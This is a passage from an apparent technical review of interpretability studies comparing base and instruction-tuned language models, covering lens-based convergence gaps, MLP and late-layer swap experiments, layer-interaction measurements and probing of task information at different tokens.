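| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.2 nats, the base model's prediction settles at layer 2 and the tuned model's at layer 4. The two models' final predictions are identical, so matching them for confidence would not remove this difference in layer. Most of the change toward the final prediction happens in layers 2 and 3 of the base model, but in the last layer of the tuned model.

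We can add a second prompt, "The capital of Italy is", with the same scores but negative. A probe that tells the two prompts apart at layer 2 of the base model also works perfectly at layer 2 of the tuned model, since it needs only the sign. The cosine is 1 because the vectors point the same way. CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0 because both measures ignore overall scale. The mean shift is 0 because the two prompts cancel out. All these measures show perfect similarity between activations at every layer, so none of them detects the delay. The weights would have to differ, but the size of that difference wouldn't show whether the tuned model settles earlier or later.

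A tuned lens behaves differently because it learns to predict what the later layers usually add. At layer 2, a lens trained on the base model would learn to double the score, and one trained on the tuned model would learn to multiply it by four. Both would then give the final prediction, so the delay would disappear. If the base model's lens were used on the tuned model, it would turn a score of 1 into 2 instead of 4, and so decode the layer less well even though no coordinate had changed. The drop in decoding quality that Belrose and colleagues measured on web text could therefore reflect a difference in timing as well as in coordinates.

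The excess gap that Zhou found persisted under the tuned lens. If the lenses fitted both models well, the late layers of the tuned models must add something that a fixed map from the earlier layers can't supply, rather than only amplify an existing prediction. This could be, for example, information that attention brings in from other positions only at that depth.

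## Which layers cause the later settling?

Of the layers Zhou tested, the late MLPs have the largest effect on settling, but they probably don't cause the delay alone. Zhou swapped MLPs between the base and instruction-tuned models of each pair. Putting the tuned model's late MLPs into the base model raised the convergence gap, and the reverse swap lowered it in the tuned model. In a second run, the increase was only about a fifth as large, and MLPs just below the late layers also affected the gap.

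### Exchanging MLPs within a pair

As in the replay experiment, Zhou starts by fixing the text. One model then acts as the host. Within a chosen window of neighbouring layers, Zhou replaces the host's MLPs with those of its partner:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\text{host}}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{partner}}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention heads still belong to the host, and so does everything outside the window. Zhou decodes each layer of this hybrid, computes its gap from the hybrid's own final prediction, and averages the gap over the last fifth of the layers. The effect is the difference from the intact host:

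$$\Delta = \overline{\mathrm{gap}}_{\text{hybrid}} - \overline{\mathrm{gap}}_{\text{host}}$$

A graft puts tuned MLPs into the base model, and a swap puts base MLPs into the tuned model. If the MLPs in a window of layers cause later settling, the graft should raise the gap and the swap should lower it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the late window covers layers 19 to 31 (counting from 0), or about the top 40%. The gap is averaged over roughly layers 26 to 31. The early and middle windows cover lower layers, and neighbouring windows overlap. Zhou left out DeepSeek-V2-Lite because exchanging MLPs would mean something different in a mixture-of-experts model. These are the average effects in the five dense pairs, in nats.

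| Window exchanged | Graft (tuned MLPs in base model) | Swap (base MLPs in tuned model) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Late | +0.34 | −0.51 |

The grafts point only to the late window, since grafting into either of the other two lowers the gap slightly. The effects of the swaps differ less sharply between windows. Putting base MLPs into any of the three lowers the gap, and the middle window has almost half the effect of the late one.

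The late window's effects have the expected sign in every pair, though their size varies a lot.

| Pair | Late graft | Late swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.609 | −0.822 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.491 | −1.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.310 | −0.291 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.181 | −0.142 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.115 | −0.273 |

Gemma and Qwen account for 64% of the summed graft effect and 72% of the summed swap effect. They are also the two smallest models, so the effect might shrink as models get larger. It might instead depend on how each developer tuned its model, and five pairs are too few to tell which.

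### Random changes to the late layers

The late-layer graft raised the gap by 0.327 nats, while matched random changes to what those layers add to the residual stream raised it by 0.003. Zhou made this comparison using 120 prompts per pair and three random seeds. The result rules out the explanation that the late layers, being close to the output, are sensitive to any disturbance.

This control is fairly easy to pass, however. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so most of a random change lies outside the few directions that affect the leading tokens. An MLP from the partner model writes in directions that the output matrix can decode, whether or not that MLP has anything to do with settling.

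In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. They compared checkpoints of the same tuned model from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. When they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, the effect of the suggestion moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. As a harder control, they made the same swap in random sets of six layers. In Tulu-3-8B, some of these sets moved the effect 63% to 74% of the way, as much as the layers they had picked. Those sets included layer 17, which holds an important attention head further along the same path. Once they excluded that layer and the others they suspected, none of 20 new sets in either of the two model families moved the effect as much as 30% of the way.

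So swapping in real layers elsewhere in the model can work as well as swapping the layers under study, and a control that uses random vectors wouldn't reveal this. A useful control for Zhou's question would be to swap in late MLPs from a base model trained further on plain text alone. If they also raised the gap by 0.3 nats, the effect would have little to do with instructions.

Any hybrid also carries a risk. Tuned MLPs on top of a base model's lower layers get inputs they weren't trained on, and the result may not lie between the two models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, patching a tuned model's states into its base model moved the measured effect at layer 12 to −0.48, well past the −0.04 measured in the tuned model itself. In Zhou's experiment, the grafts and swaps had effects of opposite sign, which is some reassurance, because a mismatch between MLPs and their inputs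 would probably push both hybrids in the same direction.

### Later settling or a different final prediction?

Each hybrid's gap is measured against its own final prediction. Swapping late MLPs changes that prediction, so the gap can change even if the layers below the swap stay the same. Zhou addressed this problem earlier by matching on confidence, but did so for the intact models rather than the hybrids.

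The invented four-layer models from the previous section show how much this can matter. Their last layer adds 0.5 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" in the base model and 2.5 in the tuned one. Suppose we swap only this last layer between the two models, and that it adds the same amount whatever its input.

| Model | Score after layer 3 | Final score | Final probability of "Paris" | Gap at layer 3, nats |
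|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.003 |
| Base with tuned last layer | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.046 |
| Tuned | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.273 |
| Tuned with base last layer | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.017 |

As in Zhou's results, the graft raises the gap and the swap lowers it by a larger amount. Neither exchange changes anything at layer 3. The swapped model ends up closer to its own earlier prediction and never reaches the tuned model's, so its smaller gap does not mean that it reaches the same answer sooner.

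In this example, the tuned model's last layer supplies most of the final prediction, which supports the claim that late MLPs make a large final contribution. That claim is weaker than saying they delay the prediction, because the delay also depends on layers 2 and 3, which add less in the tuned model than in the base model. Restoring those layers would make the tuned model settle earlier without weakening its final answer. Counting how often the top token still changes in each hybrid would avoid part of this problem.

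### Is there a separate late module?

Zhou also repeated the exchanges in the same five pairs with six overlapping windows, using 600 prompts and 128 tokens of fixed text. One window is the full late window, four are parts of it, and one lies just below it as a control. For each kind of exchange, the table gives the change in the gap over the last fifth of the layers, as before, and then the change within the edited layers.

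| Window | Graft, last fifth | Graft, edited layers | Swap, last fifth | Swap, edited layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the late window | −0.001 | +0.069 | −0.384 | −2.674 |
| Full late window | +0.070 | +0.365 | −0.625 | −1.605 |
| Late, front half | +0.008 | +0.142 | −0.352 | −1.321 |
| Late, centre half | +0.022 | +0.094 | −0.352 | −0.701 |
| Late, last half | +0.050 | +0.040 | −0.443 | −0.403 |
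| Late, last quarter | +0.033 | −0.012 | −0.347 | −0.134 |

Grafting the full late window now raises the gap over the last fifth by only 0.070 nats, compared with 0.34 in the first experiment, and the interval includes zero (−0.048 to 0.189). The effect is clearer in the edited layers (+0.365, interval 0.108 to 0.629). Both experiments used the same pairs and the same kind of exchange, so the fivefold drop means that the first figure depended heavily on the prompts or some other detail of the set-up.

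The swap result held up much better, at −0.625 (interval −1.076 to −0.201), but it is less specific to the late layers than the result that nearly vanished. Replacing the MLPs just below the late window lowers the gap by 0.384 nats, more than replacing either the front half or the centre half of the late window does.

The late window also has a built-in advantage. It contains all the layers over which Zhou averages the gap, so a swap there directly edits the layers being measured. The effect of a swap in the early window must first pass through a dozen or more of the host's own layers, which may dilute it or compensate for it. The control window just below the late one lies outside the measured layers, so its −0.384 must come from a change in what the late layers receive, not from this overlap. In the layers it edits, the control swap has the largest effect in the table, −2.674 nats, although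 gaps at that depth start out larger and so can shrink more.

This would make sense if the late MLPs were the last step in a longer chain. Weng and colleagues found something similar for refusals. In the tuned models, MLPs account for most of the preference for refusal words over compliance words. Patching attention in earlier layers shifted this preference at the output, and restoring the later MLPs' original outputs removed far more of the shift than restoring those of later attention. The MLPs thus added the refusal in response to something that attention had supplied in earlier layers. Tuning also strengthened the MLPs' net contribution in all 18 pairs and that of attention in 12, so exchanging only MLPs, as Zhou did, could miss a smaller part of the change that comes from attention.

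A chain could also explain why swaps have larger effects than grafts. A swap removes the tuned MLPs from a model whose lower layers were trained with them, whereas a graft puts the tuned MLPs into a base model. Zhou's follow-up, *Same Targets, Different Computation*, finds that tuned late layers often have much less effect when they work on a base model's residual stream.

Zhou allows for most of this, concluding only that changing the late window affects the delay more than changing the other windows tested, without claiming a sharp boundary. That seems right for the swaps, but I would want to see the +0.34 result for the grafts replicated before relying on it.

 

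### What the late swap does to replies

Zhou also tested whether the late MLPs affect anything a reader would notice by having one hybrid generate its own replies. This hybrid was the tuned Gemma 3 4B with the base model's late MLPs.

| Measure | Prompts | Intact tuned model | With late swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by judges, assistant-style prompts | 225 | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| Preferred by judges, safety and format prompts | 75 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
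| Score for assistant style | 225 | 4.733 | 3.929 |
| Compliance with a requested format | 68 | 0.574 | 0.412 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 60 | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| Reasoning problems, exact answer | 40 | 0.850 | 0.925 |

The judges nearly always preferred the intact model, but the scores for knowledge and reasoning barely changed. After the swap, the model answered two fewer of the 60 MMLU questions correctly and three more of the 40 reasoning questions. This suggests that the late MLPs affect a reply's style more than its content, which would fit the idea that much of the convergence gap comes from stylistic tokens.

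But MMLU is the less sensitive measure in this comparison. With 60 questions, a real loss of ten points could easily go unnoticed, and this kind of exchange hardly changes the score at any depth. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues replaced blocks of whole layers in OLMo 2 13B with those of its partner, accuracy fell by 0.001 for the first fifth of the layers and by 0.002 for the last fifth, and rose by 0.003 for middle layers. A flat MMLU score after a late swap therefore doesn't distinguish the late layers from any others.

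The scoring method also affects which layers appear to matter. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU after removing layers. Only the earliest layers mattered much when the models were scored on the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle and late layers also caused substantial losses when the models had to write out an answer. Zhou's MMLU test is a forced choice, so it may miss damage that would show up in a written answer. The reasoning problems are better evidence that content survives, because Song and colleagues found that written solutions to maths problems were highly sensitive to the middle and late layers. Still, removing a layer is much harsher than replacing it with the base model's version, which can probably perform most of the same functions.

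The judges' preference may also overstate how much worse the replies became. If the judges were language models, formatting alone could explain some of that preference. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges strongly preferred text with markdown formatting to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. Such judges could therefore reject most replies from a late swap that mainly removed headings and bullet points.

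Format compliance doesn't fit neatly under manner or content. The swapped model met the requested format on 28 of 68 prompts, and the intact model met it on 39. When someone needs a valid table or exactly three sentences, a response in the wrong format fails the task, which is more than a change of tone.

Results from Gemma alone can't settle the question. Zhou chose it in advance because its gap responded clearly to the exchanges, and its late graft has the largest effect of the five. The late swap in OLMo 2 moves the gap by about a sixth as much, and might change the replies far less. When Zhou tested generation across all the dense pairs, the results of putting tuned late MLPs into base models were noisier. So there is better evidence that Gemma's late MLPs are necessary for its usual style than that such MLPs are enough to give a base model that style. The comparison in the table also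 includes only the late swap. If a swap in the middle layers made Gemma's replies equally unlike an assistant's, the effect on style would not be specific to the late layers.

Other behaviours do depend on middle layers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer coding model that differ in how often their programs run out of time or other resources. Exchanging layers 24 to 31 moved about half of the difference in timeouts, and exchanging layers 16 to 47 moved nearly all of it. Exchanging the layers at either end had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues' exchange between checkpoints also worked in middle layers, and affected whether the model keeps a correct answer under pressure from the user. Neither study made exchanges between a base model and its tuned version, or measured settling. But in both, later training changed the model's answers through layers well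 below the top, which a test of only the last fifth of the network would have missed.

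## Can the changed late layers work on a base model's earlier state?

The late layers of an instruction-tuned model work only partly on a base model's earlier state. Experiments that grafted and swapped MLPs had left open the possibility that the late layers finish something that earlier tuned layers start. Zhou's second study, *Same Targets, Different Computation*, follows this up. Averaged over five model pairs, the late layers push the output towards the tuned model's preferred token about a third as strongly on the base model's state as on the state they normally receive. In a model tuned only on mathematics, the late layers had as much effect on the base model's state as on their usual one, so not every kind of tuning makes them depend on the tuned layers below.

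### Four combinations of two models

The experiment splits both models at a boundary about 60% of the way up the network, such as layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. $U_B$ and $U_T$ are the upstream states that the base and tuned models produce at that boundary, and $L_B$ and $L_T$ are their layers from there to the top. Either state can go into either set of late layers, which gives the two intact models and two hybrids. Zhou replaces the state at every position of the text, and the late layers then run their own attention over it. Combining $U_B$ with $L_T$ is therefore equivalent to joining the base model's lower layers to the tuned model's upper layers. Unlike the earlier grafts, this hybrid includes the tuned attention heads.

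To score the combinations, Zhou needs a token that the tuned model prefers and one that the base model prefers. Both models get the same prompt as plain text, without a chat template, and each writes its most probable token at every step until the two disagree. Given "Name the capital of France.", for example, the base model might start another question with "Name" and the tuned model might start a reply with "The". Call the tuned model's token $t^+$ and the base model's token $t^-$. The score of a combination is its preference for the first over the second:

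$$Y(U, L) = \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^-)$$

All four combinations use the tuned model's final normalisation and output matrix, so a change in that matrix can't cause a difference between them. Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones has one effect on the base state and another on the tuned state:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_T) - Y(U_B, L_B)$$

$$\Delta_T = Y(U_T, L_T) - Y(U_T, L_B)$$

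The interaction is the difference between these effects, $C = \Delta_T - \Delta_B$. It is zero if the tuned late layers have the same effect on the base state as on the tuned state, and positive if they have a larger effect on the tuned state. It can also be negative, for instance if the tuned earlier layers have already made most of the change that the late layers would make.

### The average over five pairs

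Zhou ran this test on four of the dense pairs from the first study (all but Gemma 3 4B) and on a larger pair, Qwen2.5 32B. Half of the 600 prompts are conversational, a quarter ask for a specific format, and a quarter concern safety. The tuned late layers add 0.759 logits to the preference for the tuned model's token when they run on the base state, and 2.439 when they run on the tuned state. The interaction is the difference, 1.680 logits (interval 1.603 to 1.757). It is positive in every pair, ranging from 1.253 in Llama to 2.534 in Mistral. The 32B pair is near the low end, at 1.302.

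The two intact models differ by 4.991 logits on this score, so we can calculate how each of the four combinations scores relative to the base model.

| Upstream state | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.759 |
| Tuned | 2.552 | 4.991 |

The bottom-left entry is 4.991 minus 2.439, or 2.552 logits. This is how far the tuned earlier layers move the choice when the base model's late layers finish the computation, and it is over three times the effect of the tuned late layers on the base state. The earlier layers alone account for about 51% of the whole difference and the late layers alone for 15%, while the remaining 34% appears only when both are tuned.

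The tuned upstream state adds 4.232 logits with tuned late layers and 2.552 with base ones, and the difference is again 1.680. So the effect of the earlier layers' changes also depends on the late layers, by the same amount. Zhou calls this upstream dependence because of the question being asked, but the measurement doesn't establish a direction.

The top-ranked tokens follow the same pattern. At a first disagreement, replacing the tuned model's late layers with the base model's changes the top token in 52.9% of cases and leaves the tuned model's token on top in the other 47.1%. Running the tuned late layers on the base model's earlier state puts the tuned model's token on top in only 22.3% of cases.

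*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that a base model's later layers could use a tuned state very well. The base model's accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.0% when it received a low-dimensional part of the difference between its activations and a fine-tuned model's. Sixteen directions at layer 18 recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. However, the fine-tuning included a training signal at layer 18, which encouraged the model to carry out its new computation at that layer or earlier.

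The 0.759 logits also depend on the type of prompt. Zhou found a similar interaction of 1.812 on a separate set of 5,889 disagreements, mostly from MMLU and GSM8K, with Gemma 3 4B replacing the 32B pair. But on the base state, the tuned late layers changed the score by −1.176, pushing the choice away from the tuned model's token. On the tuned model's own state, they can have added only about 0.64. So for questions that have a right answer, the late layers didn't work on the base state, on average. The effects that carry over seem to mostly involve conversation, format and safety.

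This helps to explain why grafts had weaker effects than swaps when Zhou exchanged MLPs. In four of the intact tuned models, the late MLPs added 0.986 logits of support for the tuned model's token, while the middle ones added 0.136. In the base model, the tuned late MLPs raised the score by only 0.004, so measuring only the intact tuned models would overstate the late MLPs' role in the preference. The base model chose the tuned model's token in 25.6% of cases when given the tuned middle MLPs, compared with 18.8% when given the tuned late ones.

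### Seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B

Differences between those pairs could come from their architectures or their original training. Zhou therefore also compared seven released models, all descended from Llama-3.1-8B: Meta's instruction-tuned version, Hermes-3, three successive stages of Tulu 3, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenMath2, the model tuned on mathematics.

 

Over the same 1,400 prompts, the interaction ranges from −0.535 logits for OpenMath2 to +2.202 for the final Tulu model. The table gives the two underlying effects for five of the seven models on prompts about instructions and formats. It also gives them for OpenMath2 on mathematics prompts.

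| Tuned model | Prompts | Late layers on base state | Late layers on own state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned Llama | instructions, formats | 1.018 | 2.070 | +1.053 |
| Tulu, supervised stage | instructions, formats | 0.608 | 0.895 | +0.287 |
| Tulu, preference stage | instructions, formats | 1.065 | 2.196 | +1.131 |
| Tulu, final | instructions, formats | 1.041 | 2.407 | +1.365 |
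| OpenMath2 | instructions, formats | 1.411 | 1.052 | −0.358 |
| OpenMath2 | mathematics | 3.430 | 3.275 | −0.154 |

On mathematics, OpenMath2's late layers have the largest effects in the table, and they work about as well on a state from a model that never had the mathematical tuning. The interval for the interaction between the late layers and the earlier state includes zero (−0.450 to 0.128), so a large change in the late layers can evidently work without a matching change in the earlier ones. The instruction-following descendants have an average interaction of +1.670 on the same kind of prompt, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference between them and OpenMath2.

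One possible reason is that the base model's earlier layers already do the mathematical work that OpenMath2's late layers need. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* reports that removing a few critical layers lowers mathematical accuracy by as much as 80%, and that the same layers stay critical after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation. Zhou suggests that following instructions is different because earlier layers must first determine what kind of reply the prompt requires.

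The OpenMath2 result is less certain beyond a single token. Zhou also scored fixed continuations of eight further tokens, comparing the log probability of the tuned model's continuation with that of the base model's. On mathematics, the interaction was −4.67 (−5.52 to −3.82) with OpenMath2's final normalisation and output matrix, and +1.81 (0.98 to 2.61) with the base model's. The sign therefore depends on which model's final normalisation and output matrix are used, though this choice hardly affected the five-pair average (1.680 and 1.704). For the instruction-following descendants, the interaction grew from 1.50 at the first token to 2.71 with the eight-token continuation.

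### The stages of Tulu

The three Tulu models are successive stages of one line of training, which ends with reinforcement learning. They first disagree with the base model at different places, so Zhou also scored all three on the tokens where the base and final models first disagree. The interaction is 0.419 for the supervised model, or 29% of the final model's 1.455, and 1.216 for the preference-trained model, or 84%. OLMo 2 progresses similarly, reaching 40% after the supervised stage and 85% after the preference stage.

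This comparison puts the supervised model at a disadvantage, because it picks the final model's token only 56.9% of the time. But when Zhou used the supervised model's own tokens instead, the three interactions were 0.401, 1.146 and 1.322, so the later models still depended more on their own earlier state. This doesn't show that preference training is the cause, because each stage also brought new data and further updates.

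To check whether any further training could have the same result, Zhou trained two LoRA adapters from the same base model, one on code and one on biomedical text. They improved prediction of unseen text in their own fields by almost 5%, but their interactions on the general prompts were only −0.002 (code) and +0.018 (biomedical). On biomedical prompts, the biomedical adapter's interaction reached +0.283. The experiment with grafted MLPs lacked this sort of control, and the results on general prompts count against the idea that further training always creates a large interaction. The test is mild, though, because if an adapter barely changes what the late layers do on general prompts, there is little effect that could depend on the earlier state.

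### Ordinary words and invented codes

The released models differ in their data, training methods and number of updates, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Zhou therefore ran an experiment that changed only how a prompt requests a reply.

Every problem appears with four forms of answer: plain, JSON, XML (both structured data formats) and reversed. An ordinary instruction specifies the form in one version of the training data, and an invented code such as "::DAX::" specifies it in the other. Both versions use the same problems, target replies, training method and number of updates. For each of two base models, Zhou trained LoRA adapters three times per version on 1,928 examples and tested them on 468 cases built from 117 unseen problems. The score compares the first token of the correct reply with the base model's most likely token after a prompt that doesn't request a form.

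| Base model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average shift (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +3.053 | +9.504 | +4.134 | +5.564 (3.070 to 9.467) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.094 | +3.721 | +6.727 | +4.181 (2.106 to 6.698) |

Each number is the interaction with codes minus the interaction with ordinary words. The shift is positive in all six comparisons, although its size varies threefold between seeds. With both versions, the models produced the requested form in at least 99.8% of cases, and the overall size of the weight updates was nearly the same. So two models can learn to give identical replies while dividing the computation differently between their earlier and later layers.

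The comparison token contributes more to this result in Qwen than in Llama. If we count only the correct token's logit, the shift is almost unchanged in Llama, at 4.129, but falls to 2.152 in Qwen. More than half of Qwen's shift therefore comes from the late layers lowering the logit of the base model's top-ranked token rather than raising that of the correct one.

It's not surprising that codes increase the dependence, since the base model has never seen "::DAX::" and its upstream state can't represent the code as a request for JSON. But the increase wasn't inevitable, because late attention heads can still attend to the code's position and could have learned its meaning. The experiment shows that the adapters learned at least part of the new mapping in earlier layers.

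The experiment doesn't explain why ordinary instruction-tuned models have positive interactions. Developers mostly train those models on requests in natural language, which resembles the version with the smaller interaction. In Llama, the interaction was negative in two of the three runs with codes, and must have been even lower in the matching runs with ordinary words. The markers of a chat template are more like the invented codes, but Zhou left the template out when measuring the released pairs. The experiment shows that one property of training can change the dependence, but other properties may matter more in released models.

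### Coordinates, boundaries and disagreements

Tuned late layers could fail on a base state because the two models' coordinates don't match. Zhou tested for this by fitting the best rotation between the two models' states on half of each pair's prompts and applying it to the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 before the correction and 1.615 after. A large effect would have been surprising, given how well probes and lenses transfer between base and tuned models. However, a single rotation can't correct a mismatch that varies from prompt to prompt.

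The interaction is also positive at every boundary tested, from 40% of the network's depth up to the last layer. In four of the pairs, the last three layers alone retain 52% of the interaction, and the last layer alone retains 23%. At those higher boundaries, most of the layers previously treated as late are counted as upstream. Even the top layer of a tuned model therefore works better on the output of the tuned layers directly below it than on a base model's output, so it is hard to identify a single point where the late part begins.

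The choice of token has a larger influence. Depending on the model pair, between 31% and 60% of first disagreements fall on the first token of the reply. With a plain prompt, that's often where one model starts to answer and the other continues the text. When Zhou picked later disagreements at random, the interaction fell to 1.005, or 56% of its value at the first disagreement. Scoring the same pair of tokens at a point before the models disagreed reduced it to 3%. The late layers' dependence on earlier ones is thus concentrated where the models differ, so averages over whole replies, like those used for the convergence gap, should dilute it heavily.

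The interaction was almost the same whether the base or the tuned model wrote the preceding text. At disagreements after 4, 8 or 16 tokens, it was 1.49 on the base model's text and 1.51 on the tuned model's. But the excess convergence gap was near zero on the base model's text once the final distributions matched. The interaction and the gap may therefore reflect partly different effects of tuning, although selecting only disagreements could also produce this difference.

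### Artificial hybrids and real replies

As with the grafted MLPs, tuned late layers may malfunction on a base state. Zhou looked for signs of this by moving the base state gradually towards the tuned one, and the effect grew smoothly, with no sudden break. Random changes of the same size produced 31% of the interaction, so sensitivity to unfamiliar input may explain part of it, but probably not most.

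Zhou also tried to repair the hybrid of base state and tuned late layers. At layer 29 of Llama, adding the difference between the two states along 256 directions restored 63% of the missing preference for the tuned model's token. Random differences restored none of it, so what the base state lacks has a definite structure. Directions taken from a different descendant also helped somewhat, so they aren't specific to one way of tuning. The repair doesn't show whether the base state lacks information or contains it in a form the tuned layers can't use, and either would give a positive interaction.

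Preferring one token to another also doesn't mean a model will reach the correct answer. On GSM8K problems, Zhou found the first point where the tuned and base models disagreed about content, forced one model's token, and let the intact tuned model finish. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama solved 74.9% of the problems after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's, a gain of 3.2 points (0.5 to 5.8). For the final Tulu model, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4%, a gain of 2.5 points (0.5 to 4.5). These gains show that one token can affect the result, but they don't test the late layers, because no hybrid wrote any of the solutions. A model might also do slightly worse after any token that isn't its own first choice.

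Gains from tuning can also build up as a model writes out a solution. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave three successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B one another's written reasoning on addition problems and then asked for the answer. The three did about equally well when given the same text, and all did better when the final checkpoint had written it. Here, the earlier checkpoints could use the later one's work because they received it as ordinary text rather than as an internal state.

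### What a change "in the late layers" can mean

Patching between a base model and a specialised one shows where information affects the output during a run, but *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that training may have changed the weights somewhere else. This matters for studies such as *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which replaces one layer's hidden states in one model with those from the other and treats the change in output as that layer's causal contribution. A hidden state includes contributions from all the layers below it, so if patching it at layer 20 makes a base model behave like the tuned one, the weights responsible could be in layer 20 or any layer below.

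Joining whole stacks of layers from different checkpoints can separate these possibilities, and in some tasks it points to weights well below the top layers. *Represented but misread* combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another to study how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Tuning made these judgments worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change came from supervised training, and the joined models traced it to weights in the early layers. Tuning made several models better at judging whether negated statements are true, and the weights responsible for this improvement were in the middle layers.

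In Zhou's five pairs, the change is in the late layers only in the sense that those layers strongly favour the tuned model's token inside the tuned model. They would not have the same effect on top of the base model, and the layers below them have changed appreciably too. OpenMath2 comes closer to a change confined to the late layers, at least for the first token on which it and its base model disagree. To tell these cases apart, a study has to report the late layers' effect on both models' earlier states.

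The moral dilemmas of Konrad and colleagues would be a good test for this. In the tuned model, attention heads in layers 23 to 25 carry much of the framing's effect on the judgment. Feeding the base model's layer-22 state into the tuned upper layers would show whether those heads can use the framing as the base model represents it. If the framing still didn't change the judgment, tuning must also have changed how the earlier layers represent the framing, even though a probe can read it there both before and after tuning.

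## Which tokens carry the information about the task?

A model keeps a separate residual stream at every token, so instruction tuning could change some positions much more than others. When a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, a probe might be able to read its verdict at the words of the sentence, at the last token of the prompt, or only at the reply. Zhou swapped components or states between base and tuned models at every position at once, so those experiments can't separate these cases. In the most direct comparison so far, tuning barely changed what probes could read at the judged text, but they could read considerably more at the reply. However, the probed reply may include the answer the model has just written, in which case part of the gain there comes from probes reading that answer.

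### The judged text and the reply

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short text and an instruction to judge it with "yes" or "no". They used five tasks with 5,000 texts each. In four of them, the model judges whether the text is grammatical (BLiMP), contains a stereotype (StereoSet), makes sense as reasoning (oLMpics), or is plausible given world knowledge (EWOK). In EWOK, for example, "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's child." should get a "no". In the fifth, a theory of mind task (ToM), the model judges whether the last sentence fits the events of a short story.

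Waldis and colleagues studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. At every layer, they averaged the residual stream over the sample tokens (the text being judged) and trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer from this average. They did the same for the output tokens (the reply). They use the sample tokens as a proxy for how a model processes language and the output tokens as a proxy for how it produces language, and claim that instructions mainly affect production.

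To test which tokens carry the information about the task, researchers compared three prompts: one with the instruction before the text, one with it after the text, and one with four labelled examples instead of the instruction. The accuracy of the sample-token probe peaks at around layer 15 and varies by at most ±0.7 points between prompts. The accuracy of the output-token probe peaks at around layer 17 and varies by up to ±2.2 points.

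When the prompt puts the text first, the instruction can't affect the sample tokens, because a position can attend only to earlier positions. The small spread therefore means that putting the instruction first adds almost nothing to what a linear probe can recover from the text. The replies are also nearly as accurate, with 63% correct when the text comes first and 66% when the instruction does. So these models can judge a text fairly well even when the instruction comes after it. This supports the claim about processing without relying on the output tokens.

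Individual judgments are less stable than the averages. The two prompts with instructions produce the same judgment on only 77% of the texts, and all three prompts do so on 48%. The sample-token probes give consistent results across prompts in most layers, while the output-token probes' results vary more, as the replies do.

Waldis and colleagues also tested whether the probes score higher where the replies are more accurate, across models, tasks and prompts. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Reply accuracy correlates with the output-token probe's scores at 0.62 and with the sample-token probe's scores at −0.15. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.62 means the two rankings put 81% of all pairs in the same order.

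The negative correlation probably comes from mixing tasks, since a probe may easily classify texts from one task even though models judge those texts badly when asked. When Waldis and colleagues compared the probes with the models' behaviour text by text within each task, all the correlations were positive.

| Task | Sample-token probe and behaviour | Output-token probe and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
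| EWOK | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| StereoSet | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| BLiMP | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| oLMpics | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| ToM | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The output tokens follow behaviour more closely in every task, but the difference is smaller than the gap between 0.62 and −0.15 suggests, and it nearly disappears in ToM.

### Before and after tuning

Waldis and colleagues compared base and tuned models using only the prompt with the instruction first. At the sample tokens, the curves of the base and tuned models nearly coincide in all five tasks. The tuned models score slightly higher in the upper layers, but the peak stays at the same layer. At the output tokens, the probes are consistently and substantially more accurate in the tuned models. The gains are largest for oLMpics, EWOK and ToM, and more modest for BLiMP and StereoSet. The paper plots these differences but doesn't give figures for them.

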